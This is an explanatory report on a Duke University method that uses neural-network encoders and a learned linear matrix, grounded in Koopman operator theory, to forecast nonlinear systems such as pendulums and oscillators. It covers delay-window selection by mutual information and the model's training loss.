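# Duke University's AI method for deriving compact linear equations from the motion of complex systems

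## The Duke study and the idea of linear equations for nonlinear motion

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule, such as a swinging pendulum, an electrical circuit or the weather. For most such systems the rule is nonlinear, which makes it hard to solve and even harder to analyse as a whole. Samuel Moore, Brian Mann and Boyuan Chen, engineers at Duke University in North Carolina, built a machine-learning method that takes recordings of a system's motion and finds a few new variables whose change over time obeys linear equations. Mathematicians know how to solve equations of this kind completely.

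Their paper appeared online in *npj Complexity* on 17 December 2025, according to the university's announcement, Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025). A preprint, Moore, Mann and Chen's *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings* (2024), had been public since 1 November 2024. The technical details and numbers that this report attributes to the authors come from the preprint, and the journal text may differ in places. The US National Science Foundation, the Army Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the defence research agency DARPA funded the work.

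A trained model consists of a matrix and two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a short stretch of measurements into a few numbers called latent variables. The matrix, G, gives each latent variable's rate of change as a weighted sum of all the latent variables, so a standard formula yields their values at any later time. The decoder turns those values back into the measured quantities, such as an angle and a speed.

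The model therefore contains no formula in the measured quantities, and press coverage can mislead on this point. The Brighter Side of News' *New AI system helps scientists understand complex systems that change over time* refers to "simple rules you can write down", which is true of the matrix G. For a simulated pendulum, the Duke researchers use three latent variables, so G has only nine entries. But each latent variable is the output of a neural network, and the entries of G don't show how to compute it from the pendulum's angle. Other methods, which serve a different purpose, search for written formulas in the measured quantities.

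Duke's announcement compares the method to describing a cannonball's flight, which depends on wind, drag and air temperature but can be closely approximated from exit velocity and angle alone. Both aim for a short description, but the cannonball example leaves out minor influences, whereas Moore and colleagues change the variables they use to describe the motion.

### States, attractors and basins

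The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a pendulum these are the angle θ from the vertical and the angular speed ω. With the values in the preprint (a rod one metre long, gravity of 9.81 and a friction coefficient of 0.2) the rule of motion is

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −9.81 sin θ − 0.2 ω

Equations are linear when each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. The top line meets this condition, but the bottom line doesn't because it contains a sine. For small swings, engineers replace sin θ with θ, and at 0.1 radians (about six degrees) the two differ by less than 0.2 per cent. At 90 degrees, the replacement overstates the pull of gravity by 57 per cent. When the pendulum is upright, it predicts the strongest pull, although the true pull is zero. The linear version also has the same period at every amplitude, whereas a frictionless pendulum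 released from 90 degrees takes about 18 per cent longer per swing than one released from a small angle.

Friction brings the pendulum to rest hanging straight down from almost any start. A state or repeating pattern that a system settles into like this is called an attractor. The exactly upright position is also an equilibrium, but it is not an attractor because the slightest push makes the pendulum fall.

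An attractor can also be a motion. In a pendulum clock, the mechanism gives the pendulum a small push on each swing to replace the energy lost to friction. If the swings start too wide or too narrow, they shrink or grow until they reach the same steady size. This steady motion is a limit cycle, an isolated repeating orbit. A pendulum with no friction and no clockwork also repeats its motion, but it keeps whatever amplitude it started with. Its orbits aren't limit cycles because each has other repeating orbits arbitrarily close to it.

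Now picture a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. The standard model is the Duffing oscillator, with position x and speed v:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = x − x³ − 0.5 v

The ball can rest on the valley floors at x = −1 and x = 1, and can balance on the hilltop at x = 0. (The preprint gives the friction term a plus sign, which would add energy. Its trajectories come to rest, so the sign is presumably an error.) Each valley floor is an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin of attraction. A ball released with plenty of energy crosses the hill several times before friction traps it in one valley, and a slight change in its starting state can make it end up in the other. In a plot of position against speed, the two basins therefore wind around each other in a spiral.

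### Why linear equations are easier

The linear equation dz/dt = μz, with a single variable, has the solution z(t) = e^(μt) z(0), which grows if μ is positive and decays if μ is negative. A system of linear equations, dz/dt = Gz, has the solution z(t) = e^(Gt) z(0), and the matrix exponential is routine to compute. The solution generally splits into independent modes, each following the one-variable formula with its own μ, an eigenvalue of G. If μ is complex, its real part gives the rate of growth or decay and its imaginary part gives the frequency of oscillation.

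The linear equations for a pendulum making small swings have two eigenvalues, −0.1 + 3.13i and −0.1 − 3.13i. From these one can calculate, without a simulation, that the pendulum completes a swing about every two seconds and that its amplitude falls to 37 per cent of its starting value in ten seconds. The same eigenvalues apply to every starting state of the linear equations. The sum of any two possible motions is also a possible motion, and doubling the starting state doubles the path, so an analysis made near the equilibrium holds for all states of these equations.

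Nonlinear equations lack this property. In *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, a long review of the field, Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021) observe that no overarching framework exists for characterising nonlinear systems. Researchers usually linearise the equations separately around each equilibrium. For the frictionless double well, the review gives eigenvalues of 1 and −1 on the hilltop and ±√2 i in each valley. These describe a ball moving slowly off the hilltop and a ball rocking gently at the bottom of a valley. Each description holds only close to its equilibrium, and the three together don't predict where a fast ball will go.

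Linear equations are convenient, but they can describe only a narrow range of behavior. A linear system has either one isolated equilibrium or a whole line, plane or larger space of equilibria, never two or three separate ones. It also cannot have a limit cycle, which is an isolated repeating orbit, because enlarging any repeating orbit by one per cent gives another repeating orbit. Linear equations therefore seem unable to reproduce a clock, let alone a ball with two places to rest. An approach dating back to 1931 gets around at least the difficulty with the clock.

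### Koopman's operator

In that year the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed to follow functions of the state instead of the state itself. Any quantity that one can compute from the state will serve, such as the height of the pendulum's bob, 1 − cos θ. Let the rule of motion be dx/dt = f(x), and let Fᵗ(x) denote the state that the system reaches a time t after being at x. The Koopman operator Kᵗ acts on a function h like this:

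(Kᵗh)(x) = h(Fᵗ(x))

It turns "the height now" into "the height t seconds from now", with both understood as functions of the present state. This operator is linear however nonlinear the motion may be:

Kᵗ(a h₁ + b h₂) = a Kᵗh₁ + b Kᵗh₂

The rule that carries quantities forward in time is linear because of the way functions add up. For example, if a new quantity is defined as twice the height plus three times the speed, its value in five seconds will be twice the height plus three times the speed at that moment. This is true for a pendulum, a planet or a thunderstorm. *Koopman operator theory*, a recent tutorial by Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), shows in a single line of algebra that this linearity doesn't depend on the kind of motion.

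For motion in continuous time it is handier to work with rates of change. The generator G of the Koopman operator takes a function to its rate of change along the motion, which the chain rule supplies:

(Gh)(x) = dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x)

Here ∇h lists the slopes of h in each direction of the state space. The dot product multiplies each slope by the speed in that direction and adds the results. For the bob's height, Gh is ω sin θ. Moore and colleagues use G for both this operator and their learned matrix, because the matrix is a finite stand-in for the operator.

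Certain functions behave especially well under the generator. An eigenfunction φ satisfies

dφ/dt = Gφ = μφ

so that its rate of change is always the same multiple μ of its current value. Along any trajectory φ(x(t)) = e^(μt) φ(x(0)). While the state itself follows some complicated curve, an eigenfunction computed from it grows, decays or oscillates at a single fixed rate. A set of eigenfunctions is therefore a set of coordinates in which nonlinear motion looks linear, with no approximation and no restriction to small swings.

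Some eigenfunctions are familiar quantities. In the frictionless double well, the energy, v²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/4, never changes, so it is an eigenfunction with μ = 0. In their 2021 review, Brunton and colleagues use this case to warn that although the energy is valid across both valleys and the hill, it has the same value for mirror-image states and so does not show which valley the ball is in. An exact eigenfunction can carry only part of the information about the state, so a model that predicts the state needs enough eigenfunctions to recover it.

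Other eigenfunctions are exact but have singularities. For the one-variable rule dx/dt = x², the function e^(−μ/x) is an eigenfunction for any μ. By the chain rule, its slope is (μ/x²) e^(−μ/x), and multiplying by x² gives μ times the function. But the function is undefined at the equilibrium x = 0.

Koopman studied frictionless mechanical systems, and his paper contributed directly to the proofs of the ergodic theorem by John von Neumann and George Birkhoff soon afterwards. It was only in the past two decades or so that Igor Mezić and others extended the theory to systems with friction and made it a tool that engineers use to analyze data.

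### Why the exact description is usually infinite

The drawback of this linearity is that the operator acts on functions of the state, and there are infinitely many of them. Computing with it requires a finite list of functions that is closed, meaning that the rate of change of each function is a weighted sum of functions on the list. Such a list spans an invariant subspace, on which the operator reduces to an ordinary matrix.

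Occasionally a short list closes. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Koopman Invariant Subspaces and Finite Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, work through a system with one slow variable and one fast one:

dx₁/dt = −0.05 x₁

dx₂/dt = −(x₂ − x₁²)

The x₁² term makes the system nonlinear. Treating x₁² as a third variable, y, makes it linear. The rate of change of y is 2x₁ times −0.05x₁, which equals −0.1y, and the fast equation becomes dx₂/dt = −x₂ + y. The resulting three linear equations reproduce the original nonlinear system exactly and for all time.

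For the double well, the same procedure produces a list that never ends. The equation for v contains x³, so the list must include x³. The rate of change of x³ is 3x²v, so the list must also include x²v. The rate of change of x²v contains xv² and x⁵, and the powers keep increasing. The same happens with the pendulum, where sin θ brings in ω cos θ, which brings in ω² sin θ, and so on.

A similar expansion appears if one starts from eigenfunctions. The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the sum of their eigenvalues, so a single φ with rate μ gives φ² at 2μ, φ³ at 3μ and so on without end. Expressing an ordinary measurement such as the angle as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions generally requires all of these powers. Mezić introduced this sum in 2005 as Koopman mode decomposition. Where the higher powers decay faster, a few terms may describe the late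 motion well, but describing the early motion takes more terms.

For some systems, even an infinite sum is not enough. A ball in a frictionless double well can have orbits of any period from that of a gentle rocking up to infinity, the limit for a ball that only just reaches the hilltop. Its frequencies form a continuous range, which no list can enumerate. Friction removes this problem, but chaotic systems also have a continuous range of frequencies, and Mezić and colleagues need an integral alongside the sum to account for it.

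In their 2016 paper, Brunton and colleagues conclude that a finite closed list of functions that includes the state variables is "quite rare", and that no system with several equilibria has one. They describe the tradeoff as exchanging finite nonlinear dynamics for infinite linear dynamics. Their own argument still allows for a finite list, however, because any finite set of eigenfunctions is automatically closed. The need for an infinite list comes from requiring the state to be a weighted sum of the listed functions. If a nonlinear calculation can be used to recover the state, a few functions can be enough. They add that finding the eigenfunctions and inverting them to recover the state may both be hard. In the Duke method, the encoder is meant to find suitable functions and the decoder to invert them.

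### A limit cycle from three linear equations

In one textbook case both steps are possible by hand, and it happens to be a limit cycle, which linear equations supposedly cannot handle. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, give the system

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₂ − x₁(x₁² + x₂²)

dx₂/dt = x₁ + x₂ − x₂(x₁² + x₂²)

If r is the distance from the origin and α is the angle around it, the equations are dr/dt = r − r³ and dα/dt = 1. The point circles the origin at constant angular speed and drifts toward the circle of radius 1 from either inside or outside. The circle is an attracting limit cycle, and the origin is an unstable equilibrium.

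Now define three new variables:

u = x₁/r,  v = x₂/r,  w = 1/r² − 1

The pair u and v records the direction of the point as seen from the origin, and w records how far the point is from the cycle. On the cycle w is zero; inside it w is positive, and outside it w lies between −1 and 0. Because u is the cosine of α and v its sine, and α advances at rate 1, their rates of change are −v and u. For w the chain rule gives −2/r³ times (r − r³), which is −2(1/r² − 1), or −2w. Hence

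u′ = −v

v′ = u

w′ = −2w

where the prime marks a rate of change. These equations are linear and involve no approximation.

To make a prediction, start at r = 0.5. Then w = 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. After one unit of time w has shrunk by the factor e^(−2), to about 0.41. Going back through r = 1/√(1 + w) gives a radius of about 0.84. The same recipe works from outside the cycle:

| Time | w, starting at r = 0.5 | r | w, starting at r = 2 | r |
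|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.97 | −0.014 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 1.00 | −0.002 | 1.00 |

Each column of w decays exponentially. The radius changes in a more complicated way, and all of that complexity is in the formulas that convert to the new variables and back. These formulas serve as an encoder and a decoder, and the three coefficients in the linear equations serve as G. The eigenvalues are i and −i for the rotation and −2 for the approach to the cycle.

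This is consistent with the rule that linear equations have no isolated orbits. Taken by themselves, the three equations have a continuum of repeating orbits, since with w = 0 the pair (u, v) can go round a circle of any radius. But u² + v² equals 1 for every point that comes from the original plane, so the original system occupies only the surface of a cylinder in the three-dimensional space, and only one of the repeating orbits lies on that surface. The extra dimension makes this possible, which is why the linear description has three variables and the original only two.

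At the origin, u and v have no definite value and w is infinite, so the linear description covers the whole plane except that point. This matters little, because a system that starts anywhere else never reaches the origin. Systems with several attractors pose a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, continuous variables with linear dynamics cannot distinguish between the attractors.

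### Fitting linear models to recordings

Nobody could guess u, v and w for a neuron or a magnetic pendulum, and with experimental data the rule of motion is often unknown as well. The standard practical answer is dynamic mode decomposition, which Peter Schmid developed for fluid flows. It uses pairs of snapshots, where each pair records the state at some moment and the state one time step later. The method finds the matrix A that minimizes the sum of squared errors in "later state = A × earlier state" over all the pairs. The eigenvalues of A give frequencies and rates of growth or decay, and its eigenvectors give the corresponding spatial patterns. The matrix would be enormous for a flow measured at many thousands of points, so in practice the algorithm first compresses the snapshots to their few dominant patterns and fits a small matrix to those.

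The procedure is quick and needs no equations of motion. Its weakness is that it uses no functions other than the measurements themselves. On the limit-cycle system above, it would have to fit a single 2 × 2 matrix to points that move outward from radius 0.5 and points that move inward from radius 2. No matrix can do both, because if it moves one point outward, it also moves every point further along the same ray outward. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, liken the method to a one-term Taylor expansion, accurate near a stable equilibrium and unreliable far from it.

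Their remedy, extended dynamic mode decomposition, adds more terms. The user picks a dictionary of functions of the state, such as all products of powers up to some degree, or a set of bumps centred on different parts of the data. The algorithm evaluates every dictionary function on both snapshots of each pair and fits the matrix that best maps the earlier values to the later ones. If the dictionary holds only the state variables, the result is ordinary dynamic mode decomposition. With x₁, x₂ and x₁² in the dictionary, the method recovers the slow-and-fast system described earlier exactly, because that list is closed. The fit remains a least-squares problem, so the computation cannot get stuck in a false optimum.

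The difficulty then lies in choosing the dictionary of functions, and Williams and colleagues call the best choice an open question. When it is unclear which functions matter, it is natural to include many, but their number rises steeply with the size of the system. Two variables have 15 products of powers up to total degree four, counting the constant, while forty variables have 135,751 and require a matrix with about 18 billion entries.

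A larger dictionary is not necessarily better. Mezić and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-variable system in which x₁ shrinks by a tenth at each step while x₂ follows a nonlinear rule. The functions 1, x₁ and x₁² form a closed list, so the error is zero, although the list leaves out x₂. Adding x₂ brings the worst-case relative error for one step to 4.8 per cent. Adding x₂² raises it to 82.3 per cent, because the rate of change of x₂² involves functions that the dictionary lacks. Errors of this kind also build up over repeated steps. The model advances x₁ and x₁² as separate variables, and after a while the predicted x₁² no longer equals the square of the predicted x₁, so the prediction corresponds to no possible state.

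Large dictionaries do work in some cases. On the Duffing oscillator with friction, the same tutorial recovers the regions that lead to each valley, and three quite different dictionaries produce nearly the same map. But doing this reliably required 10,000 samples and dictionaries of up to 600 functions, for a system whose state is two numbers. Of the 600 eigenvalues from the largest dictionary, only 75 were greater than 0.01. The others belong to components that almost vanish within one time step. Some eigenvalues from such a fit may also be spurious, with no counterpart in the actual system.

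Moore and colleagues start from this growth, citing earlier linear models of the Duffing oscillator with 21, 100 and 1,000 variables. They argue that describing a small system in a large space makes redundancy, false modes and overfitting more likely. An overfitted model fits its training recordings but fails on new ones. Their encoder learns its functions from the data, so nobody has to choose a dictionary, and because the decoder is nonlinear, the state itself need not be among them. Koopman's theory does not guarantee that a short list of such functions exists for any given system. Moore and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether most systems have one, so the question has to be tested by experiment.

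## The input: short windows of past measurements

For the simulated pendulum, the encoder receives the current angle and speed, along with those from roughly the last second. Researchers call this use of past measurements time-delay embedding. The length of the window strongly affects the forecasts.

Let x(t) stand for the n quantities measured at time t. Moore and colleagues stack the present state on top of earlier ones:

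X(t) = [x(t), x(t − τ₀), x(t − τ₁), …, x(t − τ_d)]

The longest delay, τ_d, is the length of the window. The pendulum recordings have one sample every 0.05 seconds, and the window is 1.05 seconds long. If the window keeps every sample, it holds the present state and 21 earlier ones, or 44 numbers, which the encoder condenses into three latent variables. At the next time step, a new state enters at the top of the stack and the oldest leaves from the bottom.

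The decoder returns only the present state, two numbers for the pendulum, rather than the whole window, so the latent variables need not store the details of the past second. The forecast runs in the latent variables, so the model never has to refill the window with its own predictions. But a forecast can begin only after someone has recorded a full window of measurements.

### Takens's theorem

Time-delay embedding first became popular as a way to make up for missing measurements. If a camera records a pendulum's angle but not its speed, a single reading of 0.10 radians isn't enough to tell which way the bob is moving. But if the reading 0.05 seconds earlier was 0.08 radians, the bob is moving outward at about 0.4 radians per second, so two angles can substitute for an angle and a speed.

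The Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved a general result of this kind in 1981. *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman* (Kamb, Kaiser and colleagues, 2018) states it for a system with n state variables. A stack of at least 2n + 1 successive readings of almost any single measurement moves in the same way as the original state, up to a smooth and reversible change of coordinates. For a pendulum, this means five readings of the angle, although fewer often suffice. *Chaos as an intermittently forced linear system* (Brunton, Brunton and colleagues, 2017) notes that a recording at one point could, in principle, reveal the full dynamics of a turbulent fluid.

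The theorem assumes an endless, noise-free recording and does not specify how far apart the readings should be. Gilpin emphasises in *Deep reconstruction of strange attractors from time series* that this spacing matters a great deal in practice. Readings taken very close together are nearly identical, so noise hides the small differences between them. Readings exactly one period apart are no better, because a repeating motion gives the same value each time. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026) therefore advises against delays that are whole multiples of the dominant period.

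### Why use a window when nothing is missing?

The recordings from the Duke simulations contain every state variable, so Takens's theorem gives no reason to include past measurements, but there are two other reasons to include them.

One reason to use a window of past measurements is to reduce the effect of noise. If the errors in 22 readings of a constant quantity are independent, their average has an error about 4.7 times smaller than that of a single reading. A pendulum moves during the window, so the encoder can't simply average the readings, but it can still combine them into a better estimate of the present state than the latest reading provides.

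The other reason to use a window is that it supplies nonlinear functions of the state for approximating Koopman's operator, without anyone having to choose them. The angle half a second ago, for example, is a function of the present state, and usually a complicated nonlinear one, because computing it would mean running the motion backwards. Kamb and colleagues note that delays help in this way even when the full state is known, because a linear model may need more functions than the state variables alone provide.

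These functions are also close to forming a closed list. When time advances by one step, each entry in the stack takes the value of the entry above it, which is a linear rule. Only the newest entry needs a real prediction. If the motion repeats every four samples, even that is easy with a window of four:

x(t + 1) = x(t − 3)

The new value equals the oldest one in the window, so the linear model is exact for a wave of any shape. In *Data Driven Modeling of Nonlinear Dynamics in a Rotating Detonation Combustor*, Oexle, Breiten and Bohon (2026) use this property to model detonation waves circling in a ring-shaped combustion chamber. Adding past video frames greatly reduced the error of their linear models, which they attribute to both noise suppression and the richer set of functions.

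Chaotic motion never repeats, so the list doesn't close in this way. Brunton and colleagues stacked readings of one variable of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, and reduced the stack to a few leading patterns. A linear model fitted all the patterns well except the last, which they had to treat as an outside force. Giannakis (2020) proves in *Delay-coordinate maps, coherence, and approximate spectra of evolution operators* that, for a class of systems that includes chaotic ones, delayed measurements yield functions that behave approximately like eigenfunctions. The quality of the approximation depends partly on the length of the window.

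Access to richer functions is a weaker reason for using a window in the Duke method than in purely linear fits, because a neural network can in principle compute any reasonable function of the present state, including where the pendulum was half a second ago. If every variable is measured perfectly, the window gives the network no new information, only functions that it would otherwise have to learn. One of the team's own comparisons suggests that this help can be modest. When Moore and colleagues added delayed inputs to an earlier type of Koopman network, on noise-free simulations of a mass on a spring near a magnet, stability and predictions improved only marginally, and changes to the training objective had a larger effect.

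### Measuring what the past reveals about the present

To choose the window before training, the team uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities A and B with a finite number of possible values, it is

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. P(a, b) is the probability of seeing the pair together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each value separately. If A and B are independent, P(a, b) equals P(a) P(b), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero. Here A is a measurement now, and B is the same or a different measurement at an earlier time.

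For a small example, take a pendulum that swings steadily with a period of two seconds, and record only whether the bob is to the left or right of the vertical. Each side has a probability of one half. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the bob is on the same side at both moments three quarters of the time. "Left, left" and "right, right" then have probability 3/8 each, and the two mixed pairs have 1/8 each. Independent readings would give every pair a probability of 1/4. Hence

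I = 2 × (3/8) × log₂ 1.5 + 2 × (1/8) × log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

Other delays give the following values:

| Delay | Chance of being on the same side | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.25 s | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.5 s | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.75 s | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 1.0 s | 0% | 1 bit |

After one second the bob is always on the opposite side, so its present side can be determined from the earlier reading. Mutual information is just as high when two readings are opposites as when they agree, so its curve repeats every half swing.

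Earlier researchers mostly used such curves to set the spacing between successive readings. *Persistent Homology of Time Series through Complex Networks* (2026) describes the common heuristic of taking the delay at the first local minimum, where neighbouring readings are less redundant but still related. Moore and colleagues instead use the curves to set the total length of the window. Treating length as the important quantity has a precedent. In *State Space Reconstruction Parameters in the Analysis of Chaotic Time Series*, Kugiumtzis estimated the dimension of chaotic attractors from stacked readings and found that the result barely changed with the spacing as long as the total length stayed the same.

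### The rule and the two pendulum tests

Moore and colleagues derived their rule by training models with different windows on two simulated systems, a single pendulum and a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first and the motion is chaotic. The preprint lists these settings:

| | Single pendulum | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories for training and testing | 560 and 240 | 1,050 and 450 |
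| Standard deviation of added noise | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Latent variables | 3 | 60 |
| Forecast length in testing | 20 s | 2 s |
| Trials | 25 | 25 |

For the single pendulum, the mutual-information curves rose and fell almost periodically. Longer windows reduced the forecast error until the window covered one full cycle of the curve, and helped little beyond that. In the later experiments the team gave this pendulum a window of 1.05 seconds. Small swings have a period of about two seconds, so the window covers about half a period, as the left-and-right example would suggest. The slight excess over one second is reasonable because wide swings take longer, and without friction 1.05 seconds is half the period of a swing of about 50 degrees.

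The double pendulum's curves had no regular cycle. Some reached a local minimum at a delay of about 0.6 seconds, and the last ones did so at about 1.25 seconds, where the forecast error also levelled off.

The team uses these results to propose a lower bound for the window length. If the motion is periodic, the window should cover at least one full cycle of the mutual-information curve. Otherwise, it should be at least as long as the delay by which every curve has reached a local minimum. Computing the curves is much faster than training a model for each candidate length.

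Both criteria give a delay of about one second for the single pendulum. The curve comparing the angle with its own past reaches its first minimum after a quarter of a swing. The curve comparing the angle with past speed starts at a minimum, since the present speed gives little information about which side the bob is on. It peaks after a quarter of a swing and returns to a minimum after half a swing, or about one second. By then, both curves have reached a minimum at a delay above zero.

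### Does the rule hold for other systems?

The evidence for the rule comes from two systems, both pendulums, in which a bend in the error curve coincided with a feature of the mutual-information curves. Both tests used noisy data without a noise-free comparison, so it is unclear whether the error levelled off because the window had supplied enough functions or because it had averaged out enough noise.

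The windows the team chose for its other systems provide a further check. The periods in the table below follow from the equations and constants in the preprint.

| System | Window | Period of the motion | Window as a share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 1.05 s | 2.0 s for small swings | 52% |
| Duffing oscillator (ball in two valleys) | 1.0 s | 4.5 s for small swings in a valley | 22% |
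| Nested limit cycles | 0.95 s | 6.3 s | 15% |
| Van der Pol oscillator (an electrical circuit) | 0.95 s | at least 6.3 s | at most 15% |
| Mass on a spring near a magnet | 1.6 s | 0.8 s and 1.3 s for small swings at its two resting points | 190% and 130% |

Moore and colleagues report accurate forecasts for the nested limit cycles and the Van der Pol oscillator, using windows less than a third as long as the pendulum's pattern would require. Half a period is about 3.1 seconds for the nested limit cycles and at least that long for the Van der Pol oscillator. One full cycle of mutual information, which was enough for the single pendulum, therefore can't be a minimum for every periodic system. A short window may suffice because the present state already determines the future in these simulations.

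It is also unclear whether the team applied the rule to every system. The preprint shows mutual-information curves only for the two pendulums. Three different systems, the two in the table and a periodic version of the Lorenz-96 weather model, have the same window of 0.95 seconds, or 20 samples. That looks more like a convenient round number than the result of three separate calculations. The longest window listed, 2.0 seconds, is for the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron, but that model's constants imply that its time is measured in milliseconds.

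Among the laboratory systems, the magnetic pendulum has a window of 0.62 seconds and the double pendulum has one of 1.98 seconds. The double pendulum's window is longer than the 1.25 seconds from the simulation, but the real pendulum may not move at the same pace as the simulated one.

Other researchers have chosen different lengths. Kugiumtzis recommends at least one mean orbital period, the average time the system takes to return to the same neighbourhood. For the single pendulum that would be two seconds, twice the Duke figure, though his method uses only one measured variable. Oexle and colleagues also use one full period, that of the slowest relevant wave. In their combustor this wave repeats about 2,000 times per second, so the window is 43 frames of video recorded at 87,500 frames per second. Their error levelled off near that length, which supports matching the window to the motion,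 but not the Duke team's choice of half a swing. Brunton and colleagues anticipated 604 of 605 sudden switches in the Lorenz system with a window of only 0.1 time units, about a tenth of the orbital period that Kugiumtzis gives for that system.

A window can also be too long. In Kugiumtzis's tests on the Lorenz system with 5 per cent noise, the estimates became unreliable once the window exceeded about twice the orbital period, and more noise generally narrowed the usable range. Kamb and colleagues, however, found that their method could fail when the window was short and two eigenvalues were almost equal, presumably because similar frequencies are hard to tell apart over a short stretch.

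Choosing delays automatically remains difficult. In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025), Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues chose delays with a statistical criterion that weighs accuracy against complexity, but they consider it too slow and call for faster and more reliable methods. In *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems* (2025), an algorithm called PECUZAL found suitable delays for the Lorenz system, a model of the cell cycle and a heart recording, but failed on a double well, a chaotic neural network and a recording from a neuron. For those three, the researchers instead set the spacing at the minimum of mutual information and chose the number of delays by hand.

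## The neural network, its loss function and its training

Once the researchers have chosen a window length, the model turns each window into a forecast in three operations. The encoder, ψ, computes the latent variables, the matrix exponential of G carries them forward in time, and the decoder, ψ⁻¹, converts the result into measured quantities:

z(0) = ψ(X₀)

z(t) = e^(Gt) z(0)

x̂(t) = ψ⁻¹(z(t))

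Here z stands for the list of latent variables, and the hat marks a prediction.

The encoder and decoder are neural networks. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to them and passes the results to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, along with the entries of G, in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the recordings. The decoder, written ψ⁻¹, is a separate network that only approximates the inverse of the encoder.

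### Reaching a future time in one step

The matrix exponential is an infinite sum,

e^(Gt) = I + Gt + (Gt)²/2! + (Gt)³/3! + …

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Differentiating the sum term by term gives G times the same sum, so z(t) = e^(Gt) z(0) satisfies dz/dt = Gz at every moment. The time t enters the formula as an ordinary number. Finding the latent variables 20 seconds ahead therefore takes one matrix exponential and one multiplication, just as it does for 0.05 seconds ahead.

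For example, in the limit cycle with the hand-made variables u, v and w, the matrix exponential rotates u and v by the angle t and multiplies w by e^(−2t). A point that starts at (0.5, 0) has u = 1, v = 0 and w = 3. At t = 10, u is cos 10 = −0.84, v is sin 10 = −0.54 and w is 3e^(−20), which is practically zero, so the point is on the cycle at (−0.84, −0.54). A numerical solver that solves the original nonlinear equations in steps of 0.05 would need 200 steps to reach t = 10, each starting from the result of the one before.

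Training also takes less computation because the dynamics are linear. Moore and colleagues compute the exponentials for all future times together and multiply them by a batch of starting vectors. A nonlinear model would have to feed its predictions back in as inputs hundreds of times.

However, the formula is exact only for the learned equations. If a decay rate in G is wrong by 0.01 per second, the predicted amplitude is off by 22 per cent after 20 seconds. Training therefore has to determine G precisely, and the loss function has to penalise errors that appear only late in a forecast.

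### The five terms of the loss

Let n be the number of measured quantities, m the number of latent variables and T the number of future time steps in a training forecast. The encoded window at step j is zⱼ, and the model's prediction of it is ẑⱼ = e^(G(tⱼ − t₀)) z₀. Double bars with a small 2 mean the sum of squared entries.

**Reconstruction.** The decoder should recover the present state from the latent variables:

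L₁ = (1/n) ‖ψ⁻¹(z₀) − x₀‖²

Without this term, the encoder could discard information that the decoder needs. For instance, if the encoder kept only the pendulum's energy, the decoder could not distinguish a left swing from a right one.

**The chain-rule condition.** The latent variables should change at the rate that G gives:

L₂ = (1/m) ‖G z₀ − (∂ψ/∂X) Ẋ₀‖²

The second part of the difference is the true rate, which is the product of the encoder's slopes, ∂ψ/∂X, and the rates at which the measurements in the window are changing, Ẋ₀. In the slow-and-fast system described earlier, the variable y = x₁² has slope 2x₁, and x₁ changes at the rate −0.05x₁. At x₁ = 2, the true rate is 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4. The correct linear equation, dy/dt = −0.1y, also gives −0.4. A wrong coefficient of −0.2 would give −0.8, for a squared error of 0.16. The term penalizes latent variables whose motion isn't linear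 from one instant to the next.

Recordings contain measurements but not their rates of change. Estimating the rates from successive readings 0.05 seconds apart turns an error of 0.01 radians in each reading into an error of about 0.28 radians per second.

**Latent prediction.** The model's forecast should match the windows that the encoder computes from later measurements:

L₃ = (1/(mT)) Σ γ^(j−1) ‖ẑⱼ − zⱼ‖²

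The sum runs over the T future steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. This term penalises small errors in G that hardly affect the current rate of change but build up over hundreds of steps.

**Prediction in measured variables.** The decoded forecast should match the later measurements themselves:

L₄ = (1/(nT)) Σ γ^(j−1) ‖ψ⁻¹(ẑⱼ) − xⱼ‖²

It keeps training focused on errors in the actual angle and speed, which the latent terms can miss. For the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, the team scales each variable's error by that variable's spread. Otherwise the voltage would dominate the sum, because it varies by tens of millivolts while the other three variables are probabilities between 0 and 1.

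**The growth penalty.** No latent mode should grow for ever:

L₅ = Σ max(0, Re μⱼ)

Re μⱼ is the real part of the j-th eigenvalue of G. The penalty is zero for a mode that decays or keeps its size, and equals the growth rate for a mode that grows. A growing mode may go unnoticed in the training forecasts alone. For example, a mode that starts at a size of 0.001 and has a growth rate of 0.1 per second reaches only 0.007 by the end of a 20-second training forecast, but 22 after 100 seconds.

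The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = L₁ + α₁L₂ + α₂L₃ + α₃L₄ + α₄L₅

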